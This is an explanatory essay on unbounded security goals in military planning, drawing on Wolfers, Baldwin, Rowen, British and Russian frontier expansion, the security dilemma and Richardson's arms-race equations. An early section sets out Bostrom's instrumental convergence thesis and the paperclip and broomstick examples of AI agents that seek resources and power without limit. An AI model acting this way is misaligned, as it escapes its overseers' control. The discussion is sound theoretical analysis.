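# Insatiable security objectives and unbounded goals in military and AI planning

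## What is meant by a security objective and by an unbounded goal

A security objective is the aim of lowering the chance of loss or damage to something already held, as in the order "keep this port safe". Governments and armies give such orders all the time, usually without saying when the work is finished, and a goal with no such end point is unbounded. An unbounded goal leaves its amount, its duration or the certainty it requires without a limit, so more effort always counts as better. A bounded goal limits all three, and effort beyond those limits counts for nothing. Writers on military policy have worried about unbounded goals since the early Cold War, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) worry about them in machines.

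The officer in charge of the port can never finish carrying out her order to keep it secure. A quiet night or even a quiet year doesn't complete the order, because it still stands the next morning, and she can always find another gate to guard or another container to scan. If her superiors had told her to unload a ship instead, she would have finished when the hold was empty and could have sent the crew home.

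The U.S. Coast Guard uses a scale of three Maritime Security levels for vessels and port facilities. At Level 1, the minimum appropriate measures stay in force at all times. Level 2 adds protective measures for a period of heightened risk, and Level 3 adds more for a limited period when an incident is probable, is imminent or has occurred. The Commandant, who heads the service, can end a Level 3 alert, but this ends only the extra measures. It is reasonable for the Level 1 measures to be permanent, because a port needs guarding for as long as it exists. The scale sets how much guarding is needed by tying each set of measures to a state of threat.

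The same gap shows in the vocabulary of the U.S. Army's *FM 3-90* (2023), a field manual on tactics. To "secure" a place, in the manual's definition, a unit prevents the enemy from damaging or destroying it. To "seize" a place, the unit takes possession of it with overwhelming force, and a "raid" is an attack that seizes something temporarily, with a planned withdrawal. A seizure succeeds or fails on some particular day. Securing goes on until somebody calls it off, so the end has to come from elsewhere in the order, for instance from the mission statement, which by the manual's definition covers who, what, when, where and why. (The manual also has a term "security objective", but there it means the most important thing to protect: the port itself, rather than the aim of keeping it safe.)

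### More or less secure

In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952), which later scholars still build on, the political scientist Arnold Wolfers defined security as some degree of protection for values a nation has already acquired, such as its independence, territory or possessions. Objectively, security is the absence of threats to those values, and subjectively, it is the absence of fear for them. In both senses, a nation can have more or less security, as it can wealth or power, ranging from almost none to almost complete. The chance of loss that remains after a given protective effort is the residual risk. Absolute security would mean no residual risk, which Wolfers thought almost no country could achieve.

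How secure a state is can differ from how secure it feels. After the First World War, France insisted on additional guarantees against Germany. Other powers in the League of Nations suspected hysteria and wanted an objective evaluation of French security. Wolfers doubted that anyone could supply a strictly objective one, because the chance of a future attack is always a matter of judgement. The officer at the port must likewise judge the residual risk because she cannot measure it directly.

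Forty-five years later, Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, reworded the definition as "a low probability of damage to acquired values" to cover threats such as earthquakes. A building code leaves the threat of an earthquake unchanged but lowers the probability of damage, and most people would say that it makes a city more secure. For Baldwin, defining security requires answering only two questions, security for whom and for which values. Comparing policies requires answering five more: how much security, from what threats, by what means, at what cost, and in what time period. The objective "Keep this port safe" roughly answers the first two questions but none of the other five.

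Not everyone accepts that security comes in degrees. Baldwin quotes General Jacob L. Devers, from a 1950 memorandum by the strategist Bernard Brodie, as saying, "If we are only half secure, we are not secure at all." Barry Buzan, a scholar of international security, had a milder worry. He thought that treating security as a matter of degree raises the question of how much is enough, and that this question has no objective answer. Baldwin replied that this is exactly the question to ask. Economists have long dealt with similar questions about how to divide scarce resources among several ends, and people naturally talk of being more or less secure.

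Baldwin has the better of this exchange, but Devers's view sounds like it supplies a stopping rule, since the officer could stop once the port is secure. Whether the rule works depends on where the threshold is set. If "secure" means an annual chance of serious damage below one per cent, the port either meets that threshold or does not, and the officer can in principle do enough for the year. If "secure" means no chance of damage at all, no amount of guarding can achieve it, and any remaining gap makes the whole effort a failure. Devers's remark about the half-secure country suggests the second reading. Treating security as a matter of degree also provides no threshold until someone sets one. On either conception, the order has no end point until someone names a level of risk above zero that counts as secure enough.

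### Goals and the agents that pursue them

An objective is an outcome that someone sets out to bring about, such as having the port open on Monday. A final goal is an objective that an agent wants for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. An instrumental goal is one that an agent wants because it helps with something else. Bostrom's example is filling in a tax return, which hardly anyone has a drive to do but which averts trouble that would interfere with many other things people want.

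Security can be sought as an end in itself or as a means to something else. Wolfers observed that followers of Machiavelli treated the preservation of the state as an end in itself, while many of Wolfers's own contemporaries supported armaments because they thought a secure country could protect individual liberty. The distinction affects when to stop adding security. Someone who wants a port to be safe for the sake of trade has a reason to stop adding inspections once they hold up more cargo than attacks would. If safety is wanted for its own sake, the reason to stop has to come from some other value.

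Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a patrol boat has a one in fifty chance of saving a terminal worth $100 million, and no other use, its expected value is $2 million. A maximiser is an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected value. Suppose three guard plans have chances of 95, 98 and 98.1 per cent respectively of keeping the port undamaged through the year, and the maximiser values an undamaged port at 1, a damaged one at 0, and nothing else. The expected values are then 0.95, 0.98 and 0.981, so the maximiser takes the third plan even if it costs ten times as much as the second.

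A satisficer accepts any option that meets a set threshold. With the threshold at 0.95, it can accept the first plan and stop, but it can also accept the third, because its rule does not favour plans that use fewer resources.

The trouble in the example arises because the agent always wants the best option and only safety counts towards what is best. Maximising does not by itself make a goal unbounded. If money counted too, the agent would still maximise, but it would pass over the third plan whenever the extra tenth of a percentage point was worth less than the plan's price.

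### Limits on amount, duration and certainty

The simplest kind of unbounded goal has no limit on amount. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that maximises the number of paperclips in its future lightcone, meaning everywhere its actions could ever reach. However many paperclips exist, one more is better. The amount is harder to see in the port example because the goal is to prevent damage. There, it depends on how much damage is acceptable and to what. A cut fence may or may not count as a failure, and "the port" may end at the quays or include the ships at anchor, the fuel depot and the road inland. An officer with no instructions on these points can widen the order as far as her means allow.

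A goal can also lack a limit in duration. Another of Bostrom's imagined machines calculates decimal places of pi indefinitely. Each digit takes a small, finite amount of work, but there is no last digit. An agent's horizon is the stretch of future time whose outcomes count in its choices. Changing the horizon can change which measures are sensible, as well as how long the job lasts. In Baldwin's example of a bad relationship with the neighbours, a high fence, a fierce dog and a big gun may be useful in the short run, but befriending the neighbours may be better in the long run. Wolfers gives a case from the Versailles negotiations, where the British and the French were both discussing French security but over different periods. The British were ready to offer France short-run guarantees, and the French replied that the German danger would not become acute for some ten years.

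The third missing limit, on certainty, is the least obvious. *Task goal*, an article on the web forum LessWrong, illustrates it with the sorcerer's apprentice from the Disney film. Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it pours in water until the workshop floods. Suppose the order had been for one full cauldron by one o'clock, and the broomstick were a maximiser that scores a full cauldron at one o'clock as 1 and anything else as 0. No outcome scores above 1, so the goal looks finite.

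But expected value here is the probability that the cauldron is full, and a careful reasoner never puts that probability at exactly 1. The broomstick's cameras might be faulty, or its memory might be wrong. Each extra bucket makes it very slightly more probable that the cauldron is full, so the broomstick keeps adding buckets for as long as its strength allows. The workshop floods again, even though the order fixed both the amount and the deadline.

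The article fixes this by also specifying the certainty required. The goal becomes to carry out a plan that has at least a 95 per cent probability of filling the cauldron at least 90 per cent full. A satisficer with this rule can find such a plan, carry it out and stop. The article notes that the rule only removes the reason to go on for ever. It still permits flooding the workshop, which would also meet the threshold, and any amount of destruction after one o'clock. *Task goal* calls a goal of this kind a "task", one that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. *Task AGI*, a companion article about advanced AI systems built to do such tasks, says that tasks can be "accomplished and done".

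An equivalent order for the port might be to ensure, with a probability of at least 95 per cent, that no attack in the next twelve months closes the port for longer than a day. The amount is one day's closure, the duration is twelve months, and the certainty is 95 per cent. The figures are arbitrary, and the officer may well find the probability hard to estimate, but she could draw up a plan that meets the order and then stop adding to it.

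Baldwin asks for two of these limits directly, with the questions "How much security?" and "In what time period?". He adds the third while criticising Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations who held that states can turn to other aims only once their survival is assured. A state can approach complete assurance but never reach it, so Baldwin asks how much assurance is enough. The first and third questions are closely related because he defines security as a probability, but they still differ in practice. An officer who accepts a day's closure has limited the amount, but she may still insist on being quite sure that nothing worse will happen. She then has the same problem as in the broomstick example, and a later deadline or a smaller port would not solve it.

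### The two claims

The military claim is that a planner ordered only to seek "more security" can never finish the task. Some risk always remains, and each remaining risk is a reason to ask for more forces, bases or allies. Wolfers concluded that advice to pursue national security is meaningful only when it specifies how much security to seek and how to seek it.

The AI claim starts from instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same means useful. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper on the subject, lists the means that Bostrom and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro expected: survival, unchanged desires, self-improvement and resources. According to the claim, an agent with an open-ended goal can always use more of these, so it never has enough power. But Bostrom stated his thesis for a wide range of final goals, including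 finite ones such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, so the lack of a limit may explain only part of the behaviour he predicts.

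## Why a demand for security contains no limit of its own

Risk never reaches zero, but that alone does not show that a planner told only to seek more security can never finish. A large meteorite could destroy the port, but the officer can do nothing about it, so that risk does not keep her working. There must also be some further measure that would lower the risk, such as a second patrol boat in the harbour, and her order must give her no reason not to take it. If the officer ever stops, it will probably be because the next precaution costs too much.

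Wolfers argued in 1952 that a nation should limit how much security it seeks, though he saw why someone might be tempted to assume that "the sky is the limit", since any insecurity is an evil and a rational policymaker would want to rescue the country from it. He gave two reasons. A country gives up other things it values for each increment of security, and at some point, by something like the economists' law of diminishing returns, the gain no longer makes up for the sacrifice. A country that aims too high may also alarm others into arming against it. He also did not think that unlimited effort would bring absolute security. Only a country able to dominate the world could hope for that, and it would then face the same fears inside its own borders, probably in a worse form.

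Diminishing returns alone would not stop anyone. If each new boat lowers the risk by half as much as the one before, every boat still lowers the risk. The officer stops only when she compares the shrinking gain with what the money could buy elsewhere, and an order that mentions only security gives her no basis for that comparison.

Baldwin makes a similar point by comparing states with firms. It is reasonable to describe a firm as always wanting more profit, because profit is what remains after subtracting costs. Security, like a firm's sales, is counted before costs, so a state can sensibly turn down extra security that is too expensive. A manager told only to raise sales can keep buying advertisements long after they stop paying for themselves.

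### Prime, core and marginal value

How much a state should give up for security depends on what security is worth compared with other things. Baldwin describes three ways of judging that worth, and only one of them gives a planner a point at which to stop.

In what Baldwin calls the prime value approach, people ask what life would be like without security. The most famous answer comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that life would be solitary, poor, "nasty, brutish, and short". Many scholars have concluded that security comes before everything else, because nobody can enjoy freedom or prosperity without it. Baldwin asks the same question about breathable air, drinkable water and food. Life without any one of these would be at least as short, so each has an equally good claim to come first.

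The prime value approach also gives no reason to limit spending. If security outranks everything else and can never be complete, the next dollar should always go to security rather than to a school or a hospital. People have never lived like this. Baldwin notes that prehistoric people may have sheltered in caves for safety but went out for food, water or adventure, and that settlers often passed over secure mountain tops for riskier places with more food. Hobbes's answer supports the weaker conclusion that people need a minimum of security before they can do much else, but not that they should keep adding to it after that.

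The core value approach is more moderate. Its supporters count security as one of several especially important values, perhaps alongside political independence and economic welfare. They have to justify which values belong on the list and explain why a government should ever spend money on anything else. If core values always take priority, a government can't fund a new concert hall until no core value could benefit from the money, and security could always benefit from it.

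Baldwin prefers the marginal value approach, which measures the value of additional security rather than of security as a whole. A glass of water is worth a great deal to someone in a desert and nothing to someone drowning in a lake. Similarly, the value of another patrol boat depends on how well protected the port already is. A rational policymaker adds resources to security only while the next unit of resources would do more good there than elsewhere. This sets a stopping point, which varies between countries and over time.

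The comparison works only if its result isn't settled in advance. Baldwin complains that some scholars define security threats as urgent or drastic, which rules out minor ones by definition. Advocates have an obvious motive to use the word this way. A navy that wants frigates and a campaigner who wants pollution controls can both call their cause a matter of national security, which makes it sound petty to ask about the price.

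### When the next unit is no longer worth it

A small calculation shows what the marginal approach requires. Let p0 be the chance of a serious attack on the port this year if nobody protects it, and let x be the number of units of effort spent on protection. Suppose each unit removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. The residual risk after x units is then

p0·e^(−kx)

where e is about 2.718 and k measures how quickly effort reduces the risk. If an attack would cause a loss L and each unit of effort costs c, the expected loss and the cost of protection together come to

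p0·L·e^(−kx) + c·x

At any point, a little more effort saves k·p0·L·e^(−kx) per unit in expected losses and costs c per unit. It is worth adding effort while the saving is larger than the cost. The two are equal at

x* = (1/k)·ln(k·p0·L/c)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If k·p0·L is smaller than c, even the first bit of effort costs more than it saves, and the best amount is none.

In an invented example, the unprotected port has a 10 per cent chance of an attack that would cost $1,000 million, so the expected loss is $100 million. A patrol boat costs $1 million a year, and each boat halves the remaining risk, so k is about 0.69. The first boat saves $50 million, the second $25 million, and the sixth about $1.6 million. A seventh would save only about $0.8 million, less than its price, so the officer should stop at six. The formula gives the more exact answer of 6.1.

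If an attack would cost ten times as much, the formula adds only 3.3 boats, because each additional boat halves the expected loss. This result depends heavily on the halving assumption, which is plausible if every boat independently catches half of the attackers that the others miss. It's less plausible if all the boats share a weakness, such as a blind spot behind the fuel depot.

With less favourable returns, the residual risk might be p0/(1+x). The first boat would still halve the risk, but two would reduce it only to a third of its original level and three to a quarter. The best number of boats is then √(p0·L/c) − 1, which grows with the square root of the loss. The table compares the two assumptions, with the other figures unchanged.

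| Loss from an attack | Best number of boats if each halves the risk | Residual risk | Best number of boats if the risk is p0/(1+x) | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 million | 6.1 | 0.14% | 9 | 1% |
| $10,000 million | 9.4 | 0.014% | 30.6 | 0.32% |
| $100,000 million | 12.8 | 0.0014% | 99 | 0.1% |

Two honest planners who agree about the loss and the price can thus disagree widely about how many boats to buy, because they disagree about how well boats work. In practice, neither would know the right curve. But under either assumption there is a best number of boats, and the officer still accepts some risk when she buys that number.

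If she leaves out the cost, setting c to zero, there is no best number, because every additional boat lowers the risk. Under the halving assumption, a port with twenty boats has an expected loss of about $95 a year. A twenty-first boat would cost $1 million and reduce that loss by less than $50 a year, but an officer told to think only about safety would still want it. In practice she would stop when her budget ran out, so the limit would come from whoever set the budget.

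Treating the loss as infinite has much the same effect. As L grows, the best number of boats grows without limit. If L is literally infinite, the calculation breaks down, because any chance of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss. The port with one boat and the port with a thousand are then equally bad. People who call a loss infinite usually try instead to make its probability as small as possible, whatever that takes, and so end up with the same unlimited demand.

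### Why a military staff may leave out the cost

Politicians complained about this long before anyone wrote down the formula. In 1877 Lord Salisbury, then the British minister responsible for India, warned the viceroy, Lord Lytton, against trusting experts. He wrote that people who believe doctors will think nothing is wholesome, those who believe theologians will think nothing is innocent, and those who believe soldiers will think nothing is safe. On another occasion he said that soldiers, if given a free hand, would want to garrison the moon to protect the earth from Mars.

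The habit of mind Salisbury mocked has a sensible explanation. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington traced the military outlook to the officer's professional responsibility for the security of the state. An officer with that responsibility tends to stress dangers. He plans against what an enemy could do, because the enemy's intentions may change, and he asks for strong forces that are ready to fight. Even so, in Huntington's account officers are usually wary of war and of new commitments, and they let civilian leaders choose the political goals.

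On this view, a staff that leaves out the cost is doing its share of a job split with the treasury and the legislature. The officer at the port knows about fences and patrols, but she has no special knowledge of what a hospital is worth. If she quietly reduced her request to make room for the hospital, the people who have to choose between them would no longer know what protection they were giving up. The treasury and the legislature account for the cost, which they can do only if the staff gives them enough information.

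Whether American staffs did this was disputed around 1960. *National Security and the American Economy in the 1960's* (Rowen, 1960), a study for the Joint Economic Committee of Congress, described two camps. Supporters of the "requirements" approach began with strategy. They estimated the future threat, calculated the forces needed to meet it and presented the result as an absolute need, whatever the cost. The other camp began with the budget, because it doubted that extra defence spending achieved much and feared that it would damage the economy.

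Rowen thought both camps were wrong. A military requirement was less fixed than it looked, because it rested on uncertain guesses about the enemy's forces and about weapons that did not yet exist. It also tended to stay above the available budget, and Rowen thought its real use was as a bargaining tool. He credited the budget camp with understanding that "military demands are intrinsically insatiable" and that somebody had to limit them. But he thought its members often underestimated the military dangers and overlooked that a war would probably waste more than an inefficient Pentagon did.

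The economists Charles Hitch and Roland McKean made a related criticism of requirements in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960). A planner who lists needs and only afterwards asks whether the country can afford them has left cost out of the choice itself. The country may be able to afford the list but have better uses for the money. Hitch and McKean wanted planners to compare the costs and likely results of several ways of doing a job. In the port example, the officer would tell the treasury what four, six and eight boats would each achieve, instead of reporting a requirement for eight.

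Rowen's explanation of why the armed services seldom did this is the most useful part of his study, because it does not depend on anyone's character. The services cared about how effective the defences were, not about cost as such. They could improve effectiveness by becoming more efficient or by getting a larger budget. Becoming more efficient meant hard choices and quarrels inside the service, whereas everyone in the service could unite against the outsiders who opposed a larger budget. Under the budget rules, a service that gave up a project also had no assurance that it could spend the money on a better one, so it gained little by admitting that a project was poor value.

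The rules had brought c in the formula close to zero for the people making the request, because the country paid for each missile and the service did not have to give up anything else it wanted. Rowen proposed giving the services budgets within which they could trade one weapon for another, dollar for dollar. A service chief would then have to weigh a new bomber against the missiles he could have bought instead, but somebody else would still have to set the total budget.

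Rowen leaned towards spending more in total. The United States was then devoting just under 10 per cent of its gross national product to national security, and he thought it could afford a higher share. Buying too much protection would mostly mean losing some consumption and leisure, while buying too little risked a war. The invented port figures show the same imbalance. With six boats, the combined cost of the boats and the expected loss is about $7.6 million. Three more boats raise the total to $9.2 million, but three fewer raise it to $15.5 million. An officer who is unsure of her figures therefore has a good reason to buy an extra boat or two, but not to keep buying without limit.

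Treasuries and legislatures can also loosen the limits they are supposed to impose. Germany's constitution has a "debt brake", which restricts the government's budget deficit to 0.35 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026), a reform in 2025 exempted military spending above 1 per cent of GDP from this rule. Taxpayers will still have to service the debt, but military spending now competes less directly with other spending, such as railway repairs.

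### A one per cent chance treated as a certainty

A planner can also overspend by considering how much harm a threat could do and ignoring how likely it is. The journalist Ron Suskind described an example in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). He reported that in November 2001, when American officials were discussing whether Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda to obtain a nuclear weapon, Vice President Dick Cheney told them to treat even a one per cent chance of this as a certainty when deciding how to respond.

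In the port example, where an attack would cost $1,000 million and each boat halves the risk, a 1 per cent threat justifies three boats. If the officer pretends that the threat is certain, she wastes money on six more boats but still stops at nine.

The waste becomes harder to contain when there are many possible threats. Suppose a planner has a list of a hundred unrelated plots, each with a 1 per cent chance of being real and each needing its own countermeasures. On average one of them is real, but under Cheney's rule she prepares for all hundred as if each were certain. She can also keep adding to the list, since it is easy to imagine another plot. In principle she could ignore any plot less likely than 1 per cent, but nobody can tell a 1 per cent plot from a 0.1 per cent one, so the threshold gives her little help.

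Cheney's rule has a reasonable basis. Estimates of such small probabilities are unreliable, and a nuclear explosion in a city would be so terrible that a 1 per cent chance of it deserves a very large response. But the ordinary calculation already justifies such a response, because L is very large. A planner who keeps the probability in the calculation can still respond strongly to the nuclear plot and spend less on an equally unlikely plot that would do far less damage.

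### What states actually spend

Wolfers thought nations tend to keep their security efforts at the lowest level that gives them what they consider adequate protection, often below what their generals and statesmen recommend. He argued that security is only the absence of an evil, so people experience the effort it takes as a burden. If governments instead pursued security above everything else, military spending would take whatever their economies could spare.

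His evidence was mostly historical. Parliaments had fought over arms budgets even when nobody doubted that more arms would bring more security. The United States had neglected its security after both world wars. He anticipated the objection that states must spare no effort if they wish to survive, and answered that survival had rarely been at stake, particularly for the major powers. He also said that no country seemed to have started a preventive war for the sake of security, except perhaps Germany when Hitler attacked his neighbours. That claim looks weaker since 2003, when the American government defended the invasion of Iraq partly on preventive grounds.

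Recent spending figures mostly support him. SIPRI estimates that the world's governments spent $2,887 billion on their armed forces in 2025, after eleven consecutive years of growth. This was 2.5 per cent of world GDP, up from 2.2 per cent in 2016 and the highest share since 2009. The table gives the shares for a few countries. Those for China, Russia, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia are estimates.

| Country | Military spending as a share of GDP, 2016 | 2025 |
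|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| China | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Germany | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| United States | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Denmark | 1.2% | 3.3% |
| Poland | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Saudi Arabia | 9.2% | 6.5% |
| Russia | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Ukraine | 3.7% | 40% |

Most of these governments could spend several times as much and choose not to. Ukraine shows roughly how much a state spends when its survival is at stake. The large increases elsewhere in Europe came as Russia waged war on Ukraine, as one would expect if governments adjust their efforts to the danger they see. Wolfers's example of a state that had disarmed completely was Denmark, which now spends a larger share of its GDP on its armed forces than the United States does.

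China fits his hypothesis less neatly. Its military spending has hardly changed as a share of GDP, but its economy has grown so much that this spending rose by 62 per cent in real terms between 2016 and 2025. A government that wanted only a fixed level of protection at the lowest price would not have needed to raise spending along with output unless the danger grew at the same pace. Under the marginal approach, another possible explanation is that a country gives up less of value to buy another ship as it becomes richer. China's leaders may also want their forces for purposes other than protection, but spending figures cannot show whether they do.

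The figures are also a poor test of the claim about military planners, because they record what governments spent after treasuries and legislatures had reviewed the budget, not what the general staffs requested. A country whose generals asked for 10 per cent of GDP and got 2 would have the same figure as one whose generals asked for 2 and got it. The low shares show that states as a whole limit military spending, which is compatible with Rowen's view that the military's own demands would not stop.

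The members of NATO, the Western military alliance, have tried to agree on how much to spend on defence. In 2014 they adopted a benchmark of 2 per cent of GDP, which nine of the 32 members still fell short of in 2025, by SIPRI's count. In June 2025 they agreed on a new target of 5 per cent by 2035, according to SIPRI's *Military expenditure* (2026). Military spending competes with other uses of public money, and SIPRI's *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (2026) warns of a growing gap between the aid that major donors provide and what poorer countries need. A finance minister can use a spending target to judge whether the government has kept its promise. But the target does not specify how much risk should remain, so a general who has received the full 5 per cent can still argue that the country needs more.

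## How protective measures create new things to protect and new rivals

Protecting the port can raise two numbers that the calculation treated as fixed: the loss L that an attack would cause, and the chance p0 of an attack on an unprotected port. A base that the officer builds to guard the port adds to what she could lose, and her armed boats may frighten a neighbour into preparing an attack it had not planned. Either change raises her requirement after she has met it.

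### The expanding perimeter

Suppose the six patrol boats need an anchorage on an island at the harbour mouth. An enemy on the island could sink the boats at their moorings, so the officer has to guard the island too. That might require a radar post on the next headland, and the post would need a garrison and a road. In the same way, Wolfers thought, nations often demand bases and security zones to protect what they already hold, and the bases then become national values that need protection themselves. He wrote that this extension, taken to its logical conclusion, "does not stop short of world domination". Even then, the nation's fears would shift to internal threats.

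The logical conclusion, a perimeter that spreads over the whole world, depends on an assumption that Wolfers did not spell out. Suppose guarding the port costs $6 million a year and each outpost costs half as much to guard as the place it protects. The annual bills are then $6 million, $3 million, $1.5 million and so on, and the total never passes $12 million, however many outposts the officer adds. If each outpost costs as much to guard as the place it protects, every step adds another $6 million and the total has no limit. In general, if r is the ratio of each bill to the one before, the total approaches the first bill divided by (1 − r) when r is below 1, and otherwise grows without limit. So the perimeter spreads over the whole world only if new possessions are about as demanding as old ones, or if nobody asks whether they are worth holding. Governments do sometimes ask, and in 1952 Wolfers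 saw little sign that Britain was strengthening Hong Kong, although people had once counted colonies as part of the national territory.

Territory is only the most visible thing a state comes to protect. Jervis (1978) observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a state with more power takes on more commitments, which require still more power to meet. A small state can back out of a minor quarrel unnoticed, but when a great power does so, others may take it as a sign of weakness. Jervis quotes a French spokesman of 1930 who counted the world's respect and the country's economic interests as part of French security. An officer who has to protect the port's reputation as well as its quays can hardly give anything up, because any withdrawal damages that reputation.

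### India and its gateways

The perimeter of British India moved outward for more than a century, often against the wishes of the people in charge. In *The "Turbulent Frontier" as a Factor in British Expansion*, Galbraith (1960) noted that businessmen increasingly dominated imperial policy in the first three quarters of the nineteenth century. Many of them thought the Empire was an expensive relic and wanted the colonies to pay their own way. Parliament had also put a statement against aggression into the India Act of 1784, yet British territory still grew in India, Malaya and southern Africa.

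Galbraith explained British expansion by the "turbulent frontier". A colonial governor had wide powers, and letters to London took months. When he faced raids and disorder just beyond his border, he annexed the troublesome district to quiet it, which moved the border outward to new troublesome neighbours.

Britain conquered Sind, in what is now Pakistan, in 1843 without authority from London. *Inadvertent Expansion*, a study of conquests that nobody in the capital had ordered, quotes the defence that Lord Ellenborough, the governor-general of India, sent to Queen Victoria. He wrote that a balance of power kept the peace in Europe, but that the British had overturned every balance in India and "to exist we must continue to be supreme". Britain annexed the Punjab in 1849. These annexations extended British rule to the edge of hills and deserts that remained a frontier until the British left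 in 1947.

Britain also had to protect the sea route to India. According to Jervis, this meant that Britain could not let another state threaten South Africa or, later, Egypt, and each of these brought new fears and obligations. The statesman Arthur Balfour complained that about every five years he discovered a new sphere that Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India. He said the gateways were "getting further and further away from India", and he did not know how far west the General Staff would take them.

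Russia was approaching the same region from the north. In a dispatch of November 1864, its foreign minister, Prince Gorchakov, compared Russia with the United States, France, Holland and England. He wrote that necessity, more than ambition, had forced them all into an onward march "where the greatest difficulty is to know when to stop". *Inadvertent Expansion on the Eurasian Steppe*, the same book's chapter on Russia, opens with his words. Morrison's *Russia, Khoqand, and the search for a "Natural" Frontier, 1863–1865* describes how Russian troops were then joining two lines of forts into what they meant to be a permanent frontier. They took Tashkent the following year, partly because the forts needed a better source of supplies.

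Ellenborough and Gorchakov both had an obvious interest in describing conquest as forced on them. Simpson, in *The Frontier in British India* (2021), goes further and argues that British administrators helped create the turbulence. They feared unruly frontiers but also prized them as places to prove the worth of individual men and of colonial rule. An official with that outlook doesn't really want a quiet border, and annexing another district won't satisfy him. A general's disobedience doesn't fully explain the capture of Tashkent either, since the Russian war ministry had favoured taking the city for years.

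The figures in *Inadvertent Expansion* help to separate these explanations. Nearly one in four of the territorial gains that great powers have made since 1816 began with men on the spot acting without the capital's permission, and governments ordered the rest. The unauthorized gains were more common in places that the telegraph did not reach. When a government had to decide whether to keep what an official had seized, it mainly considered the risk of a clash with another power. Russia kept Tashkent in 1866, when it saw little such risk, but returned the Ili region in 1881 because it feared war with China.

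### The security dilemma

The states that push back may do so only because they are afraid. Jervis quotes a 1903 memorandum by W. G. Nicholson of the British army on railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the lines would cancel each other out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would.

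John Herz, a scholar of international relations, called this situation the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups with no common authority above them have to fear attack, so they gather power. This makes their neighbours less safe, so the neighbours gather power too, and nobody ends up feeling secure. Herz argued that this cycle can start even among groups that only want to keep what they have.

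Jervis defines the security dilemma as a situation in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe. Inside a country, he notes, a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Britain, by contrast, needed a navy large enough to keep the shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Before the First World War, Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German fleet was an anti-British instrument, but the British tended to forget that German colonies and trade were already vulnerable to British ships.

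In *A World Restored* (1957), his book on the settlement after the Napoleonic Wars, Henry Kissinger drew the extreme conclusion that absolute security for one power means absolute insecurity for all the others, so a state can get it only by conquest and never through a settlement the others accept. The reasoning is sound if the danger comes from other states. To reduce its chance of loss to zero, a state would have to be able to defeat every possible combination of enemies, who would then stay independent only as long as it let them. But the argument does not apply to a state that accepts some residual risk. Two neighbours may both be able to live with a 1 per cent chance of invasion, even though they could not both reduce it to zero.

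Jervis argues that two things affect how secure neighbouring states can be at the same time. If defensive weapons differ from offensive ones, a state can buy the defensive kind without threatening anyone. And if defence has the advantage, so that holding ground is easier than taking it, a large gain in one state's security reduces the others' security only slightly. What governments believe matters as much as the facts. In 1914 most governments expected whoever attacked first to win quickly. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis thinks that if the armies had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches.

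Governments can also fail to notice the dilemma. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson assured a Senate committee that only a nation planning aggression had anything to fear from the NATO treaty. A government that thinks this way will take any objection to its weapons as proof of bad intentions. It will also assume that arming costs only money, so Jervis expects it to set its security requirement too high. He also describes the opposite error, which British leaders made in the 1930s when, anxious not to repeat 1914, they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

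### Richardson's equations

Whether the response of rivals leads to an endless race or merely to a more expensive peace is partly a question of arithmetic. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who also pioneered mathematical weather forecasting, worked it out in *Generalized Foreign Politics* (1939). Let x and y be the armaments of two states, measured here by what each spends in a year. Richardson supposed that they change according to

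dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two states increase their spending. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how strongly the burden of each state's own arms holds it back. The constants g and h stand for grievances, which would lead a state to arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

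Spending stops changing when both rates are zero. Solving the two equations together gives

x* = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

with a matching expression for y. If ab is greater than kl, the two states settle at this level from any starting point. If ab is less than kl, they move away from it, and states with grievances that start unarmed will arm faster and faster.

In this example, two identical states begin with no arms, and each has a grievance of 10 and a reaction coefficient of 0.5, so kl is 0.25. Spending is in billions of dollars a year. The stable and runaway cases differ only in a and b. In the stable case, both are 1, so ab is 1, which is greater than kl. In the runaway case, both are 0.4, so ab is 0.16, which is less than kl.

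| Years from the start | Each state's spending if a = b = 1 | Each state's spending if a = b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $12.6 billion | $22.1 billion |
| 5 | $18.4 billion | $64.9 billion |
| 10 | $19.9 billion | $172 billion |
| 20 | $20.0 billion | $639 billion |

In the stable case, each state would spend $10 billion if neither reacted to the other. Their reactions double that to $20 billion because each increase prompts another half as large, which is also why the outposts doubled the cost of guarding the port. The requirement rises as the states try to meet it, but the increases shrink, so it approaches a limit.

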